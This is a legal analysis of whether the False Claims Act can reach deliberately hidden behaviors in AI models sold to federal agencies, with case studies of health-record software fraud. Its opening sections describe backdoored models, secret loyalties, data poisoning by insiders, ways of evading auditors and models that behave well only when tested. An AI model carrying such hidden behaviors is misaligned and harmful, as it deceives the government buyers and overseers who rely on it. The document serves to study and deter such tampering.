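# The False Claims Act and Federal Procurement Rules as Checks on Hidden Behaviors in AI Sold to the Government

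## Hidden behaviors in AI and how the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act is the United States' main civil law against people and companies that cheat the federal government on contracts. Congress passed it in 1863, during the Civil War, after investigations into suppliers who had billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods. A person still violates it by asking the government for money while knowing that something about the request is false. The government can recover three times what it lost, plus a fixed penalty for each false request. A private citizen who knows about the fraud can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

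The government now buys a great deal of AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Agencies use AI models to analyze intelligence, research policy and write software. An inspector can take apart a rifle or a spreadsheet program to see what its maker built into it, but a language model learns its behavior from enormous amounts of text, and nobody can reliably determine that behavior by examining the finished product. So a supplier, or one engineer working for a supplier, could train a model to do something the buyer knows nothing about.

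A hidden behavior here is something that a person deliberately made a model do and that nobody disclosed to the buyer. This excludes the many odd behaviors that models learn without anyone intending them, even though some of those do harm. Liability under the False Claims Act depends on what people knew, so intended behavior is the natural place to start.

### Three kinds of hidden behavior

Banerjee and Aarne sort hidden behaviors by how sophisticated they are. The simplest is systematic bias, where someone trains a model to lean one way on political questions in every conversation. If officials used such a model to prepare policy briefings, each briefing might tilt slightly toward the interests of a foreign adversary. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying kind, because evaluators can expose a constant tilt by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics. They add that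 people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. A lawyer would also find it hard to prove that a supplier lied about neutrality if the parties never shared a definition of it.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase, a random string of characters or a feature of the setting. One of the paper's examples is a coding assistant that writes subtle security flaws into code when context indicates that it is working on US government software, but writes good code everywhere else. To avoid discovery, an attacker can keep the rate of flaws within the normal range for AI-written software. The attacker can also require two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a specific agency, which the developer's testers would have little reason to type.

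A secret loyalty is a broader hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or group across many situations. It needs no trigger, because the model can identify opportunities without one. If a regulatory agency's staff all used an assistant secretly loyal to the chief executive of the company that built it, the assistant might soften a draft rule that would cost the company money, and a week later leave an embarrassing complaint out of a summary. The two acts appear unrelated, which makes the pattern hard to spot. Banerjee and Aarne rate this as the most severe threat in the long run, though they judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for anybody. Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already built a narrower version by training open models from the Qwen 2.5 family to favor one party under specific conditions, which is between a backdoor and a full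 secret loyalty.

An outsider can try to plant a hidden behavior in a model by putting text on public websites and hoping that a developer collects it for training. Anthropic researchers found that just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the outsider can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters, or what the model learns from it. An insider is in a much better position. After the first, broad stage of training, developers shape a model further with smaller and mostly private datasets, and a staff member with access to those can study the filters and write examples that will pass them. Someone with enough access could also train a doctored copy of the model separately and swap it for the real one.

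Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over the internal review meant to catch tampering. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly on the training data and the model and attract less attention. The difference matters in law, because a company knows about tampering that its chief executive ordered but may not know about tampering by one rogue engineer.

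Buyers rarely find hidden behaviors by testing, because a backdoor stays dormant unless a tester happens to use its trigger, and because buyers can usually question a model but not see its weights (the numbers that store what it learned) or its training data. Lamerton and Roger gave models a hidden loyalty and found that auditors who could only question them could not, with realistic resources, tell them from clean ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. Access to the weights and training data helps but does not guarantee detection. In an exercise run by Marks and colleagues (2025), three teams with both found a planted objective, while a fourth team with neither did not. But a more recent attack, Phantom Transfer, poisons training data in a way that even an AI reviewer told exactly how the attack works cannot pick out the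 bad examples.

An agency is therefore more likely to learn of tampering from a person who saw it happen than from its own tests. The False Claims Act is worth considering here, despite its limits, because it pays people to come forward.

### Who is liable, and what a claim is

The U.S. Code's *False claims* section (31 U.S.C. 3729) lists seven kinds of forbidden conduct. The two most important are knowingly presenting, or causing someone else to present, a false or fraudulent claim for payment, and knowingly making or using a false record or statement that is material to such a claim. Conspiring to do either is a separate violation.

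The word "causes" is the important one for AI because the engineer who plants a backdoor does not send the invoices. An accounts clerk who knows nothing about the backdoor does, perhaps a year later. On a natural reading, the engineer still caused a false claim, at least if the engineer knew that the company would bill an agency for the model. A defendant would reply that this stretches causation too far, and could cite the Supreme Court's description of the Act as aimed at those who present false claims or "directly induce" them. That defense would be weaker for an engineer who built a backdoor specifically for a government edition of a model than for one who tampered with a general model that the sales team later happened to sell to an agency.

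The Act also covers anyone who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids an obligation to pay the government, and a retained overpayment counts as such an obligation. A supplier that sells a model in good faith, finds a backdoor after the agency has paid, and keeps quiet could therefore be liable even though its original invoice was honest. Whether the agency "overpaid" for the model is open to argument, but the supplier could avoid the risk by disclosing the backdoor.

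A claim is any request or demand for money or property, under a contract or otherwise, that someone presents to a federal officer, employee or agent. It also includes a request made to a contractor or grantee, if the money serves a government program or interest and the government supplies or reimburses any part of it. The second part of this definition matters because agencies often get AI through intermediaries. If a developer licenses a model to a defense contractor, and the contractor builds it into a logistics system and charges the Pentagon, the developer's invoice to the contractor can be a claim.

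A claim under the Act requires a request for money or property. An agency that downloads a free model has paid nobody, so the Act's main provisions don't apply, however much damage the model later does. This is the first way in which the statute fits the threat poorly, since the harm from a secret loyalty has no particular relation to the price of the license.

### What makes a claim false

A claim can be false because the contractor certified in writing that the model has no undisclosed functions when it has one. Lawyers call this an express false certification, and it arises only if the agency asked for the statement.

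Most invoices certify very little, which is why so much litigation concerns implied certification. The leading decision is *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), which Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court. Lawyers usually call it *Escobar*, after Julio Escobar, who sued with Carmen Correa. They were the stepfather and mother of a teenager who died of a seizure in 2009 after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. According to their complaint, only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The clinic presented the woman who prescribed her medication as a psychiatrist, but she was a nurse without authority to prescribe unsupervised. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, using codes for services such as individual therapy and for job titles such as clinical social worker.

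The Court treated those codes as half-truths. They weren't outright lies, since someone had counseled the patient, but they left out important facts. The Court compared them to a man selling land who tells the buyer about two planned roads nearby but not about a third that might cut the property in half. Mentioning only two implies that there are no others, just as a bill for therapy by a social worker implies that the social worker has the qualifications the state requires.

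Thomas held that implied certification can support liability at least where two conditions hold:

- The claim does more than ask for payment. It makes specific representations about the goods or services.
- The defendant fails to disclose that it broke a material requirement of a statute, regulation or contract, and the silence makes those representations misleading.

The Court left open whether every bill implicitly represents that the sender is entitled to the money.

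Both conditions could be hard to meet in an AI case. An invoice that names a model, its version and its government edition probably counts as specific, because those details identify a product with published documentation. An invoice for "software services, March" is much less likely to count. The second condition looks harder to meet. If no statute, regulation or contract term forbids an undisclosed trigger, the supplier can argue that it broke no requirement and so had nothing to disclose.

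The opinion contains a partial answer. Thomas imagined the government ordering guns without specifying that they must shoot. A supplier who knows that the government routinely rescinds contracts for guns that don't shoot has actual knowledge that the condition matters, and a supplier who fails to see this is at least reckless. Thomas was discussing what a defendant knows, so the example does not quite establish that violating an unwritten requirement can make a claim false. Still, a coding assistant that sabotages government code seems similar to a gun that doesn't shoot, while a model whose briefings are slightly biased seems much less so. Much therefore depends on what agencies write into their contracts, and the rules for buying AI issued since 2025 matter here mainly because they might supply the missing term.

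The third theory is fraudulent inducement. If a company wins a contract by lying, every later claim under that contract is tainted, even when each invoice accurately describes what the company delivered. The idea goes back to *Marcus v. Hess* (1943), in which contractors had rigged their bids for federally funded projects. The contractors did the work, but the Supreme Court said, in a passage that Thomas quotes, that the government's money "would never have been placed in the joint fund" if its agents had known of the collusion. This theory is useful for a tampered model because it applies even when the invoices contain little detail. A false answer to a question about training security, given before the award, could be enough. But the theory doesn't cover tampering that was first ordered after the award. If a supplier gave honest answers in January and its chief executive ordered a secret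 loyalty in June, the supplier did not induce the contract by fraud.

### Knowledge

The Act applies only to a person who acts "knowingly", which means with actual knowledge that the information is false, or in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. Honest mistakes and ordinary negligence do not count, as the lawyers Scott Roybal and Jennifer Le note in Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report (2025). A supplier therefore does not violate the Act merely by running a mediocre security program and missing a backdoor.

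For a time, some courts let defendants get around the knowledge element when a rule was ambiguous. If a defendant's lawyers could come up with a reasonable reading of the rule under which the claim was true, these courts held that the defendant could not have known it was false, whatever the people involved had thought when they submitted it. This defense would have been very useful to AI suppliers.

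The Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) concerned pharmacies that had to report their "usual and customary" prices to Medicare and Medicaid. The phrase is vague, and whistleblowers alleged that the pharmacies reported their higher retail prices while selling to many customers at a discount. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains that the justices unanimously rejected the lower court's view that an objectively reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule protects a defendant. The Act's knowledge requirement depends instead on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. If the pharmacies understood the phrase correctly and thought their reported prices were wrong, they met that requirement.

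Requirements for AI use many vague terms, such as "unbiased" and "secure," that could be litigated at length. Under *SuperValu*, whether a supplier acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed. A supplier therefore can't escape liability by producing, years later, a definition of "unbiased" that its model satisfies, if internal messages show that the people who trained the model believed it broke the contract. The rule also protects suppliers. A company that sincerely and without recklessness misread a vague clause has not acted knowingly, even if a judge later finds its reading wrong.

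Recklessness is harder to establish. The Court described a reckless defendant as someone who is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway. A developer that has never had a reason to suspect its staff does not fit that description, but one might well fit it if its own security team reported that someone had altered a training dataset and its managers shipped the model to an agency without investigating. Whether a court should attribute one rogue engineer's knowledge to the whole company is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the facts of the case.

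### Materiality

A false statement must also be material, which the statute defines as "having a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing" payment. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court made this standard considerably harder to meet than the wording alone suggests. Justice Thomas called it demanding and wrote that the Act is not a means of punishing ordinary breaches of contract.

The government had argued that any violation is material so long as the defendant knows it would entitle the government to refuse payment. At oral argument its lawyers followed this to its conclusion. If a contract for health services includes a term that the contractor must use American-made staplers, then anyone who bills for those services and fails to mention a foreign stapler has violated the Act. The Court rejected that position. In its place the opinion sets out several kinds of evidence, none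 of which it treats as the only test:

- A label counts for something. If the government expressly made a requirement a condition of payment, that is relevant, but it does not decide the question.
- It helps the government to show that the defendant knew agencies consistently refuse to pay, in the ordinary run of cases, when a supplier breaks this requirement.
- If the government paid a particular claim in full although it actually knew of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.
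- If the government regularly pays claims of this type in full with actual knowledge of such violations, and has signaled no change in its position, that too is strong evidence against materiality.
- Minor or insubstantial violations are never material, and the bare option to refuse payment is not enough.

The second factor is currently little help with tampered models, because it depends on a history of refused payments. Agencies have long refused defective boots and ammunition, but they have no comparable record of refusing to pay for models with backdoors, since almost nobody has found one in a product the government bought. A plaintiff would probably have to rely on the importance of the violated requirement instead. The *Escobar* opinion leaves room for this. It described the staffing rules, on the family's account, as so central to mental health counseling that Medicaid would not have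 paid had it known of the violations. A similar argument is not hard to make about a coding assistant that writes security holes into federal systems.

An agency that doesn't know about a hidden behavior can't pay with actual knowledge of it, so a supplier who conceals the tampering well also loses its best defense, that the government knew and kept paying. The difficulty comes after discovery, when thousands of employees may depend on the model and replacing it could take months. If the agency keeps paying in full while it looks for another supplier, the defense will say that the backdoor cannot have mattered much. The agency could answer that it paid under protest, or only for a patched version, or that the earlier payments are what count. Those are decent answers, but they are stronger if an official wrote them down at the time, and an agency that wants to preserve its case should think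 about this before it pays the next invoice.

Partial knowledge is a harder case. Everyone who buys a language model knows that such models can be biased, make errors and produce insecure code, so a supplier might argue that the government has paid for years with full knowledge of those defects. But *Escobar* concerns actual knowledge that the supplier violated a requirement, and knowing that models are generally unreliable differs from knowing that someone trained this one to fail on purpose. A court that understood the technology would probably recognize that difference for a backdoor. The supplier's argument is stronger for a political bias, because accidental and deliberate bias can look identical from outside.

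### What a violator pays

A violator owes three times the government's damages, plus a civil penalty for each violation and the costs of the suit. The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, adjusted for inflation. The range has been $14,308 to $28,619 since July 2025, according to *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the online federal regulations. It would normally have risen again in 2026, but a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data on which the law bases the calculation. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

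Suppose a supplier sends an agency 36 monthly invoices over three years, for a total of $12 million. If each invoice is a false claim, the penalties come to between $515,088 and $1,030,284. If the court finds that the tampered model was worth nothing, the trebled damages are $36 million. For a large contract, the liability therefore depends mostly on how the court values what the agency received, a question on which the litigation over defective Zylon body armor is instructive. For a small contract, the penalties make up most of the liability, and they may be too small to deter a company with billions in revenue. Exclusion from new federal contracts could hurt a supplier more. Pratt’s Government Contracting Law Report notes that violators also face this exclusion, through suspension or debarment.

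A court may reduce damages under the False Claims Act from three times the government's loss to no less than two times if the violator reports early. The violator must give investigators everything it knows within 30 days of first obtaining the information and cooperate fully. It must also report before any action over the violation has begun and before it knows of an investigation. A company that discovers an engineer's backdoor therefore has about a month to decide whether to report it, and may have to decide before it understands what the backdoor does.

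The government or a whistleblower has at least six years from the violation to sue, and in some cases up to ten. This helps in cases involving backdoors, which may lie dormant for a long time before anyone has reason to look for them.

### Suits by whistleblowers

A private person, called a relator, can bring a case under the Act in the government's name, which is known as a qui tam suit. Judge Willett (2026) describes the procedure in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The relator files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, so that the defendant does not hear of it. The government has 60 days, which courts can extend for good cause, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator can proceed alone, though the government may later step in and ask the court to dismiss the suit. A successful relator generally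 receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government took over and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. For an engineer who watched a colleague tamper with a model, that could be a lot of money, although secrecy rules and other obstacles stop some of these suits early. Qui tam suits have also been challenged as unconstitutional, but on September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the one ruling that had struck down the arrangement (Littler, *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet*, 2026).

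False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the latest year with figures. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* gives that total as the highest in the Act's history, and more than $5.3 billion of it came from cases that began as qui tam suits. It also reports a record 1,297 new qui tam suits and 401 investigations that the government opened itself.

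The government's lawyers have a great deal of experience with false medical bills but little with bad software. More than $5.7 billion of the fiscal year 2025 total came from health care. The law firm Steptoe puts everything else at about $1.1 billion. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still on appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, none of which the government had collected yet. Cybersecurity is the closest existing category to a tampered model. Crowell & Moring's *The Top FCA Developments Of 2025* counts nine cybersecurity settlements worth a little over $50 million, which is more than three times the previous year's amount but less than one percent of the 2025 total.

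### Why criminal law may miss tampering

The main criminal statutes are poorly suited to prosecuting someone who plants a backdoor in an AI model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking, the transmission of malicious code and trafficking in passwords (Alston & Bird 2026), and its central offenses require access without authorization. An engineer at an AI company is authorized to train the model, and a chief executive can authorize anyone to do so. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the statute when he misused a database he was entitled to search. Banerjee and Aarne call the statute's application to authorized employees who subvert a model legally untested, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has ruled on how it applies to frontier AI models. The malicious-code offense requires unauthorized damage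 instead of unauthorized access, so a prosecutor might try it if a model corrupts an agency's systems, though hardly if it gives slanted advice. If a foreign government is behind the tampering, the Economic Espionage Act applies. The federal fraud statutes require a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of officials who had closed lanes to a bridge to punish a mayor, because they wanted political revenge. An executive who installs a secret loyalty to gain influence over policy could make a similar argument, at least if the sale of the model was incidental to the plan. Under the False Claims Act, the executive's motive is irrelevant, and liability depends on whether the executive knowingly caused a false request for payment.

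## Practice Fusion and eClinicalWorks: medical software with concealed behavior

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, faced a criminal case as well as civil claims over a concealed purpose it had built into its software. It supplied electronic health records, which doctors use to keep patients' charts and write prescriptions. In January 2020 it admitted taking money from an opioid maker to build alerts that would lead doctors to prescribe more opioids, and it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve the criminal and civil cases. Another vendor, eClinicalWorks, had settled in 2017 for $155 million, including small payments by its staff, after the government accused it of rigging its software to pass a certification test. In both cases, the government said the false claims came from health care providers who used the software and did not know that anything was wrong. Neither case depended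 on a bill that the company itself had sent to a federal agency.

### Practice Fusion's opioid alerts

Practice Fusion gave its software to doctors for free and earned money partly from drug companies that paid for "clinical decision support" alerts. These alerts appear while a doctor is seeing a patient and suggest something to consider, such as a test. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company agreed to as part of its deal with prosecutors, talks with the opioid maker began in the fall of 2013. The two companies discussed using the software to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they dropped that idea and built an alert to increase sales instead.

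The opioid company that prosecutors first called "Pharma Co. X" was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. Practice Fusion understood that publicity about the dangers of opioids was making doctors prescribe fewer of them, at lower doses, and that this worried Purdue. One employee estimated that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, roughly six to eight times its cost. The same employee told colleagues to leave these figures out of the written proposal and explain them to the client in person. The proposal also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

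The contract took effect in March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, and the money came from its marketing department. The two companies wrote in the contract that the project would follow national medical guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe Purdue's products, although both understood that its purpose was to encourage those prescriptions.

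The finished program had three alerts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had chronic pain or repeatedly reported moderate or severe pain. The third called for a treatment plan and offered nine options, including physical therapy, surgery and "opioid therapy," with extended-release opioids named in parentheses. Purdue wanted to sell these long-acting drugs, and its marketers had asked for them to be listed. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the change. That same March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start patients on immediate-release opioids and to reserve long-acting ones for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies read this advice but did not use it.

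The alerts carried no brand name, and the government contended that they looked like unbiased medical information, though a doctor who knew the guidelines might have found the menu odd. They ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that doctors were shifting toward extended-release opioids and presented data in which those drugs did worst at reducing pain. A Purdue lawyer there had reservations and considered pausing the program. Practice Fusion then sent documents for a legal review that left out the program's commercial purpose, and the alerts stayed on for more than two years.

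Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts led to additional prescriptions, and that doctors who saw them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The first admission matters more. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, since doctors who see more patients in pain would both receive more alerts and prescribe more opioids.

### The criminal and civil settlements

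The prosecutors' own investigators discovered the scheme, according to Ring (2020) in *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) states that Practice Fusion repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company in writing that they did not regard it as cooperating, and from then on they conducted part of the investigation covertly. Practice Fusion began to cooperate, and removed its sponsored alerts, only after prosecutors warned in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

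The criminal charges concerned only the Purdue alert. Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies, taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so, under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids payments in return for recommending goods or services that a federal health program will pay for. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company met their terms. The company paid a fine of $25,398,300 and forfeited $959,700, the amount promised in the Purdue contract.

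The civil part was much larger, at $118.6 million. It resolved allegations about thirteen other alert deals with drug companies and a separate allegation that Practice Fusion had lied to get its software certified. About $113.4 million went to the federal government and up to $5.2 million to the states, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Restitution was exactly half of the federal share, so the company apparently paid about double what the government counted as its loss. At trial, it risked paying triple. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the company admitted no liability beyond what it had already conceded in the criminal case. The agreement leaves individuals open to suit but required none of them to pay.

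Practice Fusion also had to hire an outside organization to approve any sponsored alert before it went live. That organization later resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied it adequate access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of its expenses, and had not replaced it. The company denied breaching the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted eleven more weeks of supervision, according to the Department of Justice's *Practice Fusion, Inc* (2022). An agency that kept using a tampered model under outside supervision could have similar problems, because the supervisor would depend on the supplier for access.

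### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

In 2009 Congress began to pay doctors and hospitals to replace paper charts with electronic ones. An individual practitioner could collect up to $43,720 over five years through Medicare, or up to $63,750 over six years through Medicaid. To qualify, the practitioner had to use certified software and state each year that it was certified. To get its software certified, a vendor had to attest that it met a list of federal criteria and then pass a test run by an approved outside body. The test followed published scripts, so vendors knew every step in advance.

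One criterion concerned RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dosage. If a doctor's software and a pharmacy's software both use these codes, the pharmacy is less likely to misread the prescription. According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, staff at eClinicalWorks read the script and saw which sixteen drugs the tester would prescribe. They then hardcoded those drugs' codes, typing them directly into the software submitted for testing, instead of building the ability to look up any code in the database. The software passed in July 2013. It passed again in May 2015, when the certifier retested it with the same sixteen drugs, although it still did not send RxNorm codes with real prescriptions.

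The complaint also lists failures that look less deliberate, such as audit logs that did not reliably record what users had done and, in some situations, a failure to check whether a customized drug would interact dangerously with another. The company told VTDigger (2017) that it had tested its software before release to make sure it met the program's requirements, and had dealt with certification problems through the government's own process. It settled before any court ruled on the claims.

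Brendan Delaney, a software technician who worked for New York City, brought the case. He was installing eClinicalWorks at the Rikers Island jail complex when he noticed numerous problems that seemed to put patients at risk, iNFOnews reported. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's $155M Settlement with Electronic Health Record Vendor* dates his complaint to May 1, 2015, and the government's decision to join the case to January 2017. The government's summary of that first complaint mentions "bugs and problems" but not the sixteen codes. Delaney may therefore have given investigators a reason to look, and they may have found the shortcut themselves in the company's internal records.

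The company and three of its founders, including chief executive Girish Navani, became jointly liable for $154.92 million, so the government could demand the whole sum from any of them. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* also reports payments by three employees. Jagan Vaithilingam, the developer in charge of the RxNorm feature, paid $50,000. Bryan Sequeira, who had submitted the final certification application, and Robert Lynes, another project manager, paid $15,000 each. These sums are small, but they show the government will pursue the people who build a deceptive feature as well as their employer. Delaney received about $30 million, or 19 percent of the settlement.

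The $155 million settlement covered the sixteen codes, the other alleged defects, and an allegation that the company had paid customers to promote its software, including about $392,000 for referrals and for hosting visits by prospective buyers.

### How a vendor became liable for its customers' claims

Both cases depended on the Act's ban on causing someone else to present a false claim. In the eClinicalWorks case, the government's reasoning went as follows:

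- In April 2013 the company attested to its certifier that the software met the federal criteria. This was false.
- The certifier, relying on the attestation and a rigged test, issued a certificate.
- Health care providers told the government that they were using certified software and asked for their incentive payments. By November 2016, 39,480 of them had done so.
- The government paid.

The providers made the second false statement in this chain without knowing it was false, so they did not violate the Act, which requires knowledge, but the company that misled them did. For the same reason, an AI developer that conceals a backdoor from a defense contractor could be liable when the contractor assures the Pentagon in good faith that its system has no hidden functions.

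A defendant could attack the third step because the software did have a certificate, so a doctor who said it was certified was literally telling the truth. The government argued that a product that failed the criteria did not qualify as certified technology, even with a certificate, and that an honest application would have failed. I find this persuasive when a vendor has cheated on the test, but no judge ruled on it in this case.

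Practice Fusion settled similar allegations. The government alleged that the company had told its certifier that users could export a standard summary for every patient at once, when several versions of the software could not do this. After receiving the certificate, the company disabled the export feature.

Its opioid alerts created liability in a different way. If a doctor saw the alert and prescribed OxyContin to a Medicare patient, the resulting claim might accurately state the patient, the drug and the price. But Congress had provided in 2010 that any claim for items or services "resulting from" a violation of the Anti-Kickback Statute is false under the Act. Purdue's payment therefore made the claim false.

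Practice Fusion's case complicates the point that the Act does not reach free software. Doctors paid nothing for the company's product, but the company was still liable because they used it to generate their own claims. Similarly, if a contractor prepares its bills with a free AI model that was secretly trained by its maker to inflate them, the maker may have caused false claims. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that developers without a government contract can also be liable if they sell to contractors and know that government requirements apply to the product.

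### How far the comparison with AI holds

Practice Fusion's alerts have a lot in common with a secret loyalty. Doctors relied on software that served the interests of a company they did not know was involved, and no single alert would have revealed the pattern. Two days after prosecutors announced the settlement, Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) presented the case as a warning about AI in medical decisions.

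But the alerts followed fixed rules on a single subject, and an expert could compare their on-screen wording with the guidelines. A language model loyal to Purdue could have phrased its advice differently for every patient, or mentioned the alternatives with less enthusiasm. Salespeople, clinicians and the client also had to negotiate the design of the alerts by email, which left excellent evidence of intent. A few people with access to a model's training data could instill a loyalty with far less correspondence, which would make their knowledge harder to prove.

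The legal differences matter more. If nobody had paid Practice Fusion and its chief executive had ordered the same alert out of loyalty to Purdue, doctors would have been just as badly misled, but without a kickback the prescriptions would not automatically have produced false claims. Prosecutors would have had to find some other falsehood, perhaps that particular patients did not need the drug. They would face much the same problem with an executive who trains a model to serve the executive's own interests. Even if an outsider paid for the model's loyalty, the Anti-Kickback Statute concerns federal health programs, so it would not apply to a model that an agency uses to plan troop movements.

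The eClinicalWorks shortcut resembles an AI model's behaving well only when it is being evaluated. Stanley Nachimson, a health technology expert quoted in RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, compared the shortcut to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The comparison with AI fits a developer that trains a model on the questions in a published safety test. The model gets an excellent score, but the buyer learns little from it about anything beyond those questions.

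The eClinicalWorks software is a poor comparison for a backdoored model. It handled sixteen drugs correctly but lacked the proper codes for all the others, so a tester could have exposed the problem by trying a seventeenth. A backdoored model behaves properly on nearly every input and badly on a rare one, so a few new questions would probably miss the backdoor. New questions would also fail to expose a model that can recognize a test, as long as the test still looked like one. Delaney found problems in ordinary use because the software had so many faults, whereas a technician installing a backdoored model might see nothing wrong for years.

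Intent could also be harder to prove with an AI model. Typing in exactly the sixteen codes on the test is hard to explain innocently, but a model can memorize test questions without anyone planning it, because they were on websites in its training data. The government would need messages or witnesses to show that somebody put the questions in the training data on purpose.

The government also had a written standard, a federal regulation that required RxNorm. The software either used it or did not, and doctors could not collect the money without certified software, so both falsity and materiality were fairly easy to argue. AI has had no equivalent, at least in general regulation. O'Melveny's lawyers wrote in March 2026 that the country had no comprehensive federal scheme for AI, and that guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was too general for a particular company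 to determine what compliance requires. If a supplier trains its model on a safety test and then tells an agency that the model "passed safety testing," the statement may be literally true. The agency could call it a half-truth, but it would be better off with a contract that specified what the testing had to establish.

### Later settlements

The eClinicalWorks case led to a new kind of False Claims Act settlement. Colette Matzzie, a whistleblower lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that the government had never before held a health-record software vendor to account for failing to meet federal standards. In *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), Ropes & Gray read the settlement as a sign that such software would face closer scrutiny.

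More cases followed. Greenway Health settled for $57.25 million in 2019, and Vermont's chief federal prosecutor, Christina Nolan, warned other vendors to consider themselves "on notice," as Dorsey & Whitney's *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government's Effort* (2020) recounts. Practice Fusion settled less than a year later. The government then joined a whistleblower's suit against Modernizing Medicine, in which the Department of Justice filed the *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2022). It also joined one against NextGen Healthcare, which agreed to pay $31 million to settle allegations that included giving customers credits worth up to $10,000 when their recommendations led to a sale. By then the Vermont office alone had resolved five investigations.

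So the government has continued to obtain settlements using this theory. Settlements support the theory less than a series of court decisions would, because a company may settle a doubtful case to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The incentive payments behind the certification cases have also ended, in 2016 for Medicare and 2021 for Medicaid, so a new case about concealed software behavior would usually have to involve some other federal payment.

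The government is still interested in software that steers doctors. In July 2025, according to O'Melveny, a joint working group of the Justice Department and the health department named six enforcement priorities, including the manipulation of health-record systems to drive inappropriate use of Medicare-covered products. In February 2026, the health department's inspector general listed prompts to physicians through those systems, including AI-generated ones, as potentially abusive and fraudulent.

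## Cisco and Illumina: products sold with undisclosed security flaws

Cisco, the networking company, paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle claims that it had sold government agencies surveillance software with undisclosed security flaws. Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle similar claims. Neither case depended on a break-in, because the government treated the sale itself as the fraud. It would have to do the same for a backdoor that nobody had yet triggered. Nobody accused either company of adding flaws on purpose, so these were not cases of hidden behavior.

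### Cisco's camera software

In 2007 Cisco bought BroadWare and turned its product into the Video Surveillance Manager, software that lets an organization run many cameras from a central server. James Glenn worked for NetDesign, a Danish Cisco partner that encouraged its staff to look for weaknesses in the systems it used. In October 2008 he found several in Cisco's software. Glenn alleged that someone with access to a single camera could watch every feed, delete recordings, collect users' passwords and gain permanent administrator access without leaving a record. Many customers ran the server on the same network as their other computers, so an intruder might reach those too.

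Glenn sent Cisco a report with screenshots and explained the problem on a conference call that December. By his account, a Cisco manager told him there was "no quick fix." NetDesign fired him in March 2009, citing economic reasons, though he believed the firing was retaliation. In 2010, with the software still unfixed, he asked a relative to warn the FBI that Los Angeles International Airport was using it. He filed a qui tam suit in May 2011.

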